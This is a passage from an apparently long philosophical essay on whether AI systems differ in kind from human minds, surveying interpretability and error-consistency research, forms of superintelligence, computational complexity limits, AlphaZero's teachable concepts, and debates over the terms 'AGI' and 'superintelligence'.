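In her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who asked in 2023 what the nature of chatbots' intelligence was if it wasn't human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose a vocabulary for this question, in which an intelligence is *familiar* to the degree that it resembles ours and *strange* to the degree that it doesn't. It is outwardly familiar if it acts like us, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same cognitive mechanisms. Block's Martians are outwardly familiar and inwardly strange. Both kinds of familiarity are matters of degree and depend on who "we" are. A dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and a neighbour's is usually more familiar than a hunter-gatherer's.

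They expect AI to be the strangest intelligence we have met. Their main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a computer misclassify it. The alterations evidently carry real information about what things look like, which networks can use and people can't see. Critics have instead taken such mistakes as proof that the networks understand nothing. The evidence for the first explanation comes from a 2019 experiment in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs until a network misidentified them, labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on these pictures alone. Practically every label looked wrong to people, but the new network classified ordinary photographs correctly about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten categories.

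Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to flight, which evolved separately in several lineages with different anatomy and therefore different weaknesses. They argue that one bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it. That seems fair, but a pattern of mistakes is some of the best evidence we have about how a system works.

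### Inside the models

Researchers can also examine a network directly. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas that came between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had reached "Austin" by two steps that a person would recognise, and hadn't just retrieved a stored sentence.

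The same researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by the third method above, estimating the size of the sum along one path and finding the last digit along another. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. Its inner workings seem strange here, but people also wrongly describe how they reached their answers, and some do estimate first.

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, made a more ambitious claim of likeness. According to global workspace theory, most of what a brain does is automatic, and a small part becomes available to many processes at once, so that a person can report it and reason with it. The paper argues that language models have developed something similar. Bownds (2026) summarises the method in *Do Language Models Have a Global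 Workspace?* A tool called the Jacobian lens measures how much each internal activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts, and so picks out the concepts the model is ready to put into words. The researchers call this set of concepts the J-space, and it had all five workspace properties they tested for.

The lens selects representations by their effect on what the model says, so one of the similarities, that the model can report them, is built into the method. The model also uses the same representations for deliberate reasoning and in flexible ways, which is more interesting because the lens doesn't select for that. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the finding in a band of the model's intermediate layers. They developed the workspace theory of the brain, and they discussed the work with Lindsey while the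 paper was still changing, partly in response to their queries. They are therefore unusually well informed, but not entirely detached.

Even if the finding holds up, the likeness is in how the systems are organised. In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, loops between distant brain regions keep a thought active. In a standard language model, activity passes through the layers once for each token, always in the same direction, and information that has to last must go through the stored record of earlier tokens. So "global workspace" may itself be a kind defined by its function, with two different mechanisms.

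In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, whatever they trained on. To test this, they gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then checked whether items that were close neighbours in one network were also neighbours in the other. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, so the two networks shared roughly one neighbour in six. If each item has ten neighbours among a thousand items, chance would give one in a hundred. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

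In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of people's brains during reading and listening. The best models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in one set of recordings. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and found that much of the match came from simple properties, such as how long a sentence was, where it came in the passage, and which words it contained. The match therefore shows that the models and the brains responded to the same text, but doesn't establish that they processed it in the same way.

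There is also evidence that models lack something people have. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), Borazjanizadeh and McClelland argue that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, depend mainly on which words occur together and so fail to form consistent representations of the things a text describes. For example, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent's name, could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. People also recall some things better in one direction, but someone who has just told us that Mary is Tom's mother can usually say who Mary's son is. Models can make this connection too when both names are in the prompt, so the weakness concerns how they store facts from training.

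### Whether they make the same mistakes

Two good students will agree on most answers simply because both are usually right, so researchers who compare errors have to correct for accuracy. If one observer is right with probability $p_1$ and another with probability $p_2$, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

$$c = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

of the items. Error consistency compares the observed share $o$ with this:

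$$\kappa = \frac{o - c}{1 - c}$$

Suppose a person and a network each identify 80 per cent of a set of pictures. Then $c$ is 0.68. If they are right or wrong together on 84 per cent of the pictures, $\kappa$ is 0.5, and they find many of the same pictures hard. If they are right or wrong together on 70 per cent, $\kappa$ is only 0.06, although both still score 80 per cent.

In 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues applied this measure to about 85,000 trials in which 90 people identified distorted pictures. The best networks were by then at least as accurate as people on most of the sets, but they still got different pictures wrong. Networks trained on much larger image collections came closer to the human pattern of errors, so part of the difference may have been due to training data rather than design.

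Language models share some human mistakes. Many people accept the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, even though it doesn't follow from the premises. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models, like people, reason better when the logical answer is also believable. It is hard to tell whether the models have this bias because they reason as we do or because they learned from text written by people who have it.

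Other mistakes reflect the models' training. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved thirteen places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was likely and 13 per cent when it was unlikely, although the rule was the same. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did much better on similar ciphers, but its accuracy still fell from 92 per cent to 47 as the sentences became less likely. A person decoding letter by letter might also make more mistakes on unlikely sentences, but the difference would probably be smaller. These models are now well out of date, and the gap may have narrowed since.

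Language models also resemble one another in the mistakes they make. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared several hundred models in 2025 and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree 33 per cent of the time. Some of the agreement must come from questions that would also mislead people, but the more accurate models agreed especially often, even when different companies had built them.

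A model can closely match people on one set of tests and differ from them on tests just outside that set. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices in nearly all of those experiments better than psychologists' specialised theories did. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues then tested its short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur repeated as many as 256.

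### One function, two mechanisms

The tests for a difference in kind give different results for the two labels. "General", in the sense of competence and learning across new subjects, could cover both people and machines. There is a strong case that today's models have the competence and a weaker case that they have the learning. If a model did pass the year-long trial, the label would be useful because we could infer from it that the model would probably cope with the next unfamiliar job too. The label would also describe a real similarity between people and machines if minds that do such work have to develop some of the same organisation, such as intermediate steps and a workspace. The evidence for that is suggestive, and much of it comes from a company that studies its own models.

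There is a good case that "language model" names a kind of its own. Knowing that a system is a language model lets us predict that it will tend to do worse when the right answer is an improbable string of words, and that other models will often make the same mistakes. Its architecture and training explain much of this. The gap between such systems and people is wide today, though engineers may fill it with intermediate designs, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about it.

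The two classifications are compatible. Vertebrates and octopuses both have camera-like eyes, but in vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and pass back through them to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. In octopuses the fibres run behind the cells. An anatomist who had studied only human eyes could correctly predict that an octopus's eye has a lens, but would be wrong to predict a blind spot.

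## Whether a superintelligence would think what humans cannot

Two minds that work differently may still arrive at the same ideas, but one may also understand things the other never could. If a machine had that advantage over humans, there would be good reason to call it different in kind. However, most descriptions of superintelligence are of machines that do what people do, only much better.

### Faster, more numerous or better

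Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any current system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter.

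The simplest speed superintelligence would be a simulated human brain running on fast hardware. If it ran at 10,000 times normal speed, a cup falling from a table would seem to it to take about an hour to land. The original person could have had any of its thoughts with more time, so this form of superintelligence differs from us only in degree.

The collective form is less clear, because Bostrom measures it against the best performance of the present day. That boundary moves whenever people become better organised, so it is largely conventional. Participants in the reading group noted that humanity as a whole already far outperforms any individual, and that Bostrom shows little interest in this. Adding minds may also achieve less than expected. One participant estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Another, who had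 worked on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries were gone and that each of his experiments had been much harder than the one before.

Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. But if people could eventually build a superintelligence, that wouldn't make them equivalent to one, so the argument doesn't show that the forms are alike. Bostrom plainly claims a difference in kind from human minds only for the quality form.

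### The case for thoughts beyond us

Extra time doesn't help an animal that lacks the right concept. Noam Chomsky gives the example of a maze that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. Rats can learn many mazes, but presumably no rat would ever learn this one. Bostrom uses a similar comparison to define quality superintelligence, which he describes as a mind at least as far above ours as ours is above an elephant's or a chimpanzee's.

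Humans very likely have limits on what they can think, as apes do, since they are only the first species to discover quantum mechanics. But the step from apes to humans may have been unusual. If our ancestors gained a way of building new concepts out of old ones, as the work on relational reasoning suggests, there may be no other step as large.

Bostrom also points to people who lack one specific ability. Someone with congenital amusia may be unable to recognise a simple tune but be normal in most other ways. Bostrom infers that there could be talents no human has, which a machine could have without more computing power than a brain. This seems likely, but someone who lacks a talent may still be able to understand an explanation. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist born without any colour vision, mastered the physics and physiology of colour, though he wrote that he had not learned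 from any of it what colours are like.

Some human limits can be measured. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people with experience of statistics to interpret graphs of variables that affected one another. They did much worse with four interacting variables than with three, and no better than chance with five. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* suggests why evolution might have left us with so little working memory. If a mind tries out every ordering of the ideas it holds, five ideas give 120 orderings and nine give 362,880, about 3,000 times as much work. A machine that could hold nine ideas together might immediately see a relationship that we could only work through piece by piece.

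In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if no concept it can form would let it grasp that property. He thinks people are closed to whatever feature of the brain produces consciousness, because we know consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and neither gives us a concept that links the two. He doesn't regard the feature as supernatural, and he allows that a mind built differently might find it easy to understand.

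Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals because a monkey understands neither our questions nor the answers, while we at least seem to understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. We may still be unable to answer it, but centuries of failure don't prove that we are. People wondered for thousands of years what makes the sun shine before they had the nuclear physics to find out.

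### Better equipment

Deutsch, who holds that people can explain anything that can be explained, rejects the idea that some thoughts are beyond us. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If our brains lack only speed and memory, Deutsch says, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something qualitative that no equipment could supply, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers an appeal to the supernatural. On this view, a superintelligence would just be a thinker with better equipment, which people could use too.

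The charge of supernaturalism fails, because a chimpanzee could correctly suspect that there was more to physics than it could follow without believing in magic. Deutsch can answer that people, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers, but that is the claim Rees doubts.

His point about equipment is harder to dismiss, though it depends on what we mean by understanding something *with the help of* a computer. One participant in the discussion says that, with an endless notebook and endless time, he could probably calculate an enormous value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and still not understand the result. Another says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic without any idea why, and that if he had forgotten a rule, he couldn't have worked it out again. He thinks Einstein's pencil helped because the important points ended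 up back in Einstein's head, where Einstein could reason with them.

People get a great deal back into their heads by compressing it. A student who knows what a derivative is can treat as a single item what once took mathematicians pages to set out. Suppose a person can combine only four ideas at a time, but can then treat the combination as one idea. Ten layers of this cover

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

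elementary ideas, so a small working memory is no barrier to understanding something vast if it comes apart in this way. The method fails for a problem in which everything interacts directly with everything else, since no four parts make sense without the others. Bostrom expects the problems that only a quality superintelligence could solve to be roughly of this type. Deutsch needs every true explanation to be divisible into steps a person can take in, which universal computation doesn't guarantee.

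### What a millionfold speed-up buys

Even if people could understand everything in principle, they might not have the time. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that some differences in quantity are so vast that we have to consider them differences in quality as well, such as the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

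Gödel gave a mathematical version in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. To find out whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols, a computer could try every string of that length. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1 and $n$ is 1,000, there are $2^{1000}$ strings to try. If every atom in the observable universe (about $10^{80}$) had checked $10^{18}$ strings a second since the Big Bang, together they would have finished the search only for proofs of up to about 384 symbols.

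If a machine thinks a million times faster than a person, it gets through eight million hours of human thought in an eight-hour day, or about 900 years without a break. But each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the work of an exhaustive search. A million is roughly $2^{20}$, so the machine can search through only about 20 more choices than the person in the same time.

The benefit therefore depends on the method. Suppose a system can just solve a problem of size 50 in a day, and we then make it a million times faster:

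| Steps the method needs | Largest problem after the speed-up |
|---|---|
| $n$ | 50,000,000 |
| $n^2$ | 50,000 |
| $n^3$ | 5,000 |
| $2^n$ | 70 |

In June 2022, the psychologist Steven Pinker used this kind of reasoning against the idea of superintelligence. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, had argued that almost anyone would call a simulation of Einstein running a thousand times faster superintelligent. Given what physicists knew in 1904, he wrote, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker replied that the space of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speed-up hardly helps. By the arithmetic above, that speed-up is worth about ten yes-or-no choices. Progress depends on searching in the right places, which is a matter of quality.

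Aaronson answered that his example already included the quality, because the simulation would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before it was sped up. He chose Einstein because he didn't want to assume a mind that might not be possible. This is a good defence of the possibility of superintelligence, but only in its speed form, which is human thought in less time. The computer scientist Ernest Davis suggested speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms. He expected this to produce thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs, and he doubted that anyone could know how much more a faster Einstein would have achieved.

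Pinker also pointed out that thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster. If a tenth of the time in a research project is spent waiting for results, even an infinitely fast thinker can finish it at most ten times faster. Mateus Araújo, commenting on the debate, thought that faster thinking could still speed up discovery a great deal. He reckoned that the theoretical basis for special relativity existed by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have discovered the theory 43 years before Einstein did.

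### Whether a gap in feasibility makes a kind

Complexity theory has a distinction that behaves much like a boundary between kinds. Computer scientists generally call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. Aaronson explains that this classification hardly ever depends on how we write the problem down or which ordinary computer we use. It also lets us predict that an exponential method will soon fail on larger problems, whatever hardware runs it. The boundary isn't perfect, because some growth rates fall in between, and a method that takes $n^{10000}$ steps counts as efficient although nobody could use it.

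But the distinction is between methods, and exponential growth in the number of steps limits machines just as it limits people. A machine could avoid that growth only if it had an efficient method where we had only an exhaustive search. It could then give us the method, and we could run it on our own computers. The machine would differ from us roughly as someone who has learned long division differs from someone who hasn't.

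The tests for a difference in kind come out differently for each form of superintelligence:

| Form | Inference | Mechanism | Gap | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The same thoughts and mistakes, sooner | A human one, in the simplest case | None, since any speed is possible | Boundary depends on how much speed matters to us |
| Collective | Good at work that divides into parts | Ordinary minds and their organisation | None | Boundary moves with present performance |
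| Quality, if it exists | Success where no amount of human effort would succeed | New concepts or ways of combining them | Yes, if people can't learn the concepts | Boundary stays |

A large enough lead in speed could matter more to human life than most differences in kind do. That is a reason to prepare for it, but it would still be a difference in degree. Anyone who says that a millionfold advantage makes a new kind of mind has to say whether a thousandfold advantage does too, and complexity theory provides no threshold between the two.

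### "Smarter than humans"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly expects machines to think in ways unlike ours and would call them alien instead of superhuman.

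Kelly is right that these comparisons have no single scale, but his prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better" might be false, so being better than people at everything must mean something. The usual definitions of superintelligence require only that, because a machine that led in every domain would rank higher overall however we weighted the domains. Bostrom uses "intelligence" for a range of abilities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. Kelly criticises him for drawing intelligence as a single line, but Bostrom had noted that he did so to keep the drawing simple.

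Kelly supports his prediction with the engineer's rule that nothing can be best at everything. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Such trade-offs limit what a designer can do with *fixed* resources. A brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre has room for a general system and many specialist systems it can call on. Kelly may still be right about what engineers will build, but the rule alone doesn't show it.

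A machine could outperform people in "every domain", and so be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, while still having many weaknesses within those domains. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. They found that KataGo could misjudge large circular groups of stones. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used this weakness to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games. Although KataGo was better than people at Go overall, it was worse than a beginner at noticing this kind of danger.

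Pinker shares Kelly's suspicion of the concept. Aaronson reports that Sarah Constantin replied to Pinker by pointing out that Pinker himself defends the statistical validity of the general factor in human test scores. Pinker had compared that factor to horsepower, which is a meaningful quantity but doesn't explain how cars move. His comparison allows for a machine with far more of it than we have, but gives no reason to think such a machine would have ideas we couldn't follow.

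### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for such ideas, since the best programs have outplayed all humans for decades. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, so it could have developed its own concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such concepts and teach them to people.

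Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to its choice of one plan over another. They kept a pattern as a concept only if a second network could learn it from example positions and it looked unfamiliar compared with human games. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and tried new positions of the same type.

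All four grandmasters improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have chess knowledge that people don't yet have, but that people can grasp it. With only four players, some of the improvement could have come from practice. A bigger limitation is that Schut and colleagues discarded any concept their second network couldn't learn, so the study shows that *some* of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas are teachable but doesn't show how many are not. Learning a few concepts also didn't make any of the players AlphaZero's equal, but people can understand ideas they couldn't have produced, as a student can understand a great composer's harmony without being able to write the music.

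Go players seem to have learned from machines as well. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared, and players tried more new moves. Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings, but the researchers found that players also did better after leaving the programs' known lines.

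Machine play does look permanently opaque in one area of chess, endings with only a few pieces left on the board. Computers have worked out perfect play for every such position. In one, a king, rook and knight can force checkmate against a king and two knights, but it takes 262 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé found the moves incomprehensible and thought a grandmaster would handle such endings no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before. But the program found these moves without using any deep idea, by working backwards from every checkmate and storing the results. As far as anyone knows, the moves have no short explanation that any mind, human or artificial, could grasp.

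### Finding, checking and understanding a proof

Mathematics is another place to look for results beyond human understanding, because mathematicians can check a proof with great certainty. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Computer scientists use NP for the class of problems whose solutions we can check efficiently, and P for those we can solve efficiently. Most assume that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. Aaronson compares a world where they are the same to one in which anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. If P and NP differ, a machine might find proofs that we could check but would never have found ourselves.

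Understanding a proof is different from both. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. The mathematician William Thurston later wrote that the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. Mathematicians wanted to understand *why* it was true, and they couldn't learn that from a list of cases.

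A larger example shows that such opacity may come only from length. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that nobody can colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue without giving all three members of some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, the same colour. The proof took up 200 terabytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 15,000 lifetimes, each with fifty years of reading, to get through that much text. Yet a good student can understand each step and the overall method, which divides the problem into an enormous number of cases and eliminates each one by logic.

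Checking a proof can sometimes help people understand it. In 2020 Peter Scholze wasn't completely sure of a difficult proof he and Dustin Clausen had written, so he asked others to verify it with Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Volunteers confirmed the most doubtful part in about six months, and Scholze said the work had taught him what made the argument work.

Mathematicians have also learned from results a machine found. In 2023 a DeepMind system called FunSearch, which uses a language model to write and improve short programs, searched for large "cap sets", collections of points with no three in a line. In eight dimensions it found one with 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. Anyone can check the answer by computer. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who worked on the project, said he learned something from studying the programs. In a related problem,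 the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of the programs and used it to improve the result further.

Models found the argument in OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof and helped to check it, and neither step requires a person to understand why the argument works. If the proof is correct, mathematicians will have to find out whether it contains an idea they can use elsewhere, since being able to do that is the usual sign that they understand a proof. A reader who finds it baffling the first time learns very little about the limits of human minds, because many proofs by people are baffling on a first reading too.

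### Opaque or merely slow to learn

The strongest evidence for a difference in kind would be results that people still couldn't understand after unlimited explanation. Nobody can provide that, but we can test whether more explanation helps. Suppose a machine teaches people a new concept, and they then have to tell correct uses of it from subtly wrong ones, where guessing would score 50 per cent on average. If they score 55 per cent after ten hours of teaching, 65 after a hundred and 75 after a thousand, the concept is merely slow to learn. If they stay at 50 per cent while the explanations get longer and better, we have some reason to suspect that the concept is closed to human minds.

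People might also fail to learn the concept because the machine teaches badly or because, as with the chess endings, there is nothing to explain. Testing a second machine would help rule out these causes. It would have to learn from the same explanations as the people, without copying the first machine's parameters, and then use the concept correctly in unfamiliar cases. If several independently built machines could do this and no person could, the explanations would work for some minds but not for ours.

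People might still learn the concept if engineers added hardware to their brains. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* accepts that his future self could understand anything with enough added hardware, but doubts that this self could explain it to him as he is now. If he is right, the boundary would separate minds by how they are built, with modified people and some machines on one side and unmodified people on the other.

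Human slowness could have much the same practical effect. If learning an idea took a person only 1 per cent as long as finding it, they would still need 80,000 hours, about a full working career, to learn what a machine a million times faster found in one day. People could divide the work and choose what to study, but they would fall further behind every day, even if they could understand each idea.

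Schut and colleagues came fairly close to the experiment that would distinguish ideas that are unfamiliar to humans from ideas that humans cannot learn, because a machine student had learned every concept before the grandmasters saw it. The grandmasters made progress within a short study, which suggests that AlphaZero's ideas were unfamiliar but learnable. If machine students easily learned a concept that grandmasters never did, even after years of lessons, that would be evidence that humans cannot learn it.

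## The labels as agreements and instruments

Even if experiments showed that people could never learn some of a machine's ideas, somebody would still have to decide whether the machine was a superintelligence or only an unusual specialist. Many critics think the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" reflect only decisions like this, which researchers, companies and governments have made differently. Some of the critics' several arguments for this view establish much less than others.

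### Phlogiston and word processors

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence with phlogiston and the aether. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by supposing that fuel gives off a substance called phlogiston. But metals get heavier when they burn, and Antoine Lavoisier showed that they combine with oxygen from the air, so chemists no longer needed phlogiston to explain burning. Vallor argues that "general intelligence" likewise refers to nothing real, and that a richer scientific account can explain anything the term helped to explain. She wants scientists to help delegitimise the term, so that policymakers stop asking when AGI will arrive and instead ask which intelligent capabilities people and the planet need but lack.

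The comparison with phlogiston fits Spearman's use of the term. He proposed g as a hidden cause of a pattern in test scores, much as chemists proposed phlogiston as a hidden cause of burning, and if Thomson's model is right, g doesn't exist. Chemists gave up phlogiston after Lavoisier, but they still treat combustion as a real type of reaction. Most definitions of AGI describe what a machine can do rather than what causes its abilities, so AGI is more like combustion than phlogiston. A machine that could take over nearly any office job could still do so if scientists stopped talking about general intelligence.

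*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, makes a similar reply. Nobody looks for a scientific faculty of word processing, yet we know roughly what a word processor is and which work it took over from typists. AGI could likewise be a product that handles enough intellectual tasks that people use it instead of hiring someone. We can then accept Vallor's scientific point and keep the term. But the argument also relies on a factual claim, that many intellectual tasks "come bundled together". If they do, a machine that can do some of them will probably be able to do others, and we can draw at least a few inferences from the label.

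Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman" on the ground that such talk erases what is most important about being human. That may be a good reason not to use the word, but it doesn't affect whether a machine could outdo people in every domain on Bostrom's list.

Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, on the grounds that different problems need different abilities. She told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". If she is right, no mind can be good at everything, but some minds could still be much broader than others.

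In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender also stress the marketing. They say that the term doesn't refer to any particular imminent technology and that its definitions mostly suit the finances of whoever proposes them. In their account, talk of AGI makes a word-predicting program seem able to close gaps in social services or solve climate change, and it gives cover for abandoning the existing social contract. Much of this concerns why people use the term, and a term that helps sell a product can still name something real. But if definitions vary with their proposers' finances, a legislator who hears a company promise AGI learns very little about what the company will build.

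### Words that praise as well as describe

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means saying that it is worth having, so anyone who defines AGI, whatever their motives, has to decide which abilities are worth having in a machine. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, which treats making money as the ability to look for. Wozniak's coffee test requires a body. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI leave out physical tasks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that nobody explained why, since physical tasks are no harder to measure.

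Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard the lack of an agreed definition of AGI as natural, because people have different values, and they want more people to have a say in how the term is defined. Their later position paper adds that a shared word can hide the disagreement, as when two laboratories both say they are working towards AGI but mean different things. It also describes a "generality debt", which builds up when researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.

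This does show that measurement alone can't settle which definition to adopt. But people's values can lead them to choose a definition that describes a real difference, as astronomers' interests did when they redefined "planet". Those interests didn't create the difference. "Can learn new subjects as broadly as a person" might also describe a real class of minds, even if some people value breadth and others don't. When several definitions conflict, we can infer only that they don't all describe the same class.

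The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that for some words, such as "art" and "democracy", disputes about correct use never end. These words praise what they describe. Their standards have several parts, which people weigh differently and keep revising as new cases arise. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones finds several of these features in "intelligence" and predicts that more evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the dispute. The paper leaves open whether "AGI" meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that rival users recognise a shared exemplar. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that it is general.

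The prediction has held up so far, since the publication of GPT-6 Astra's scores did not settle how to use the word. Because the prediction is about how people use the word, it gives us reason to expect endless argument over whether to call Astra an AGI, but no reason to think that Astra has nothing important in common with people.

### A milestone nobody would notice

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay of 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from nuclear weapons. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and it changed world politics almost at once. People expect AGI to be like that, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it will have neither feature. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

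1. No particular level of capability has special significance, so there is nothing definite to observe.
2. New technology changes the economy only after firms have built products around it, trained their staff and reorganised, which has usually taken decades.
3. A capable system isn't necessarily a powerful one, because its power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do.
4. So a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

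The second step is well supported. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw most of the productivity gains only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around electric motors. The example also shows the limits of the argument, because electric motors worked on different principles from steam engines from the start. A slow effect on the economy is therefore compatible with a sharp difference between the machines.

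Only the first step bears on differences in kind, and Narayanan and Kapoor defend it less. They even mention a possible counterexample. They say a system with the design of OpenAI's o3 can't acquire new skills from experience without further training, however much engineers improve it in other ways. A machine that could do so might differ from o3 in a way that affects nearly everything else it does. Their argument works against the definitions companies use, but it doesn't rule out another definition that marks a real difference in kind.

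### Contracts, orders and accords

An announcement of AGI has consequences if a contract uses the term. OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft rights to use OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI. The phrase about economically valuable work in OpenAI's charter was too loose to decide a dispute over those rights, since it doesn't specify which work or who judges. According to Hanna and Bender, a leaked agreement between the two companies defined AGI much more precisely, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

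This is absurd as an account of intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about that much profit in 2024, mainly from advertising, so a narrow system could pass if it made enough money. A brilliant system could fail if competition kept its prices down. But a contract needs a test that accountants can apply, and if the purpose was to let an investor earn a certain return before losing its rights, profit was a sensible measure.

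In October 2025 the companies changed the arrangement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 even if the panel verified AGI, but its rights to confidential research methods would end upon verification or in 2030, whichever came first. In the announcement, the companies said who would decide but did not set out the criteria. Courts treat words like "reasonable" this way, which can work well if everyone trusts the judges. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, already doubted the word itself. Newsio (2025) reports that he told CNBC in August that AGI was "not a super useful term", partly because the nature of work keeps changing.

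On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The stated reason, according to the text of the order in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when they coined the older term. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

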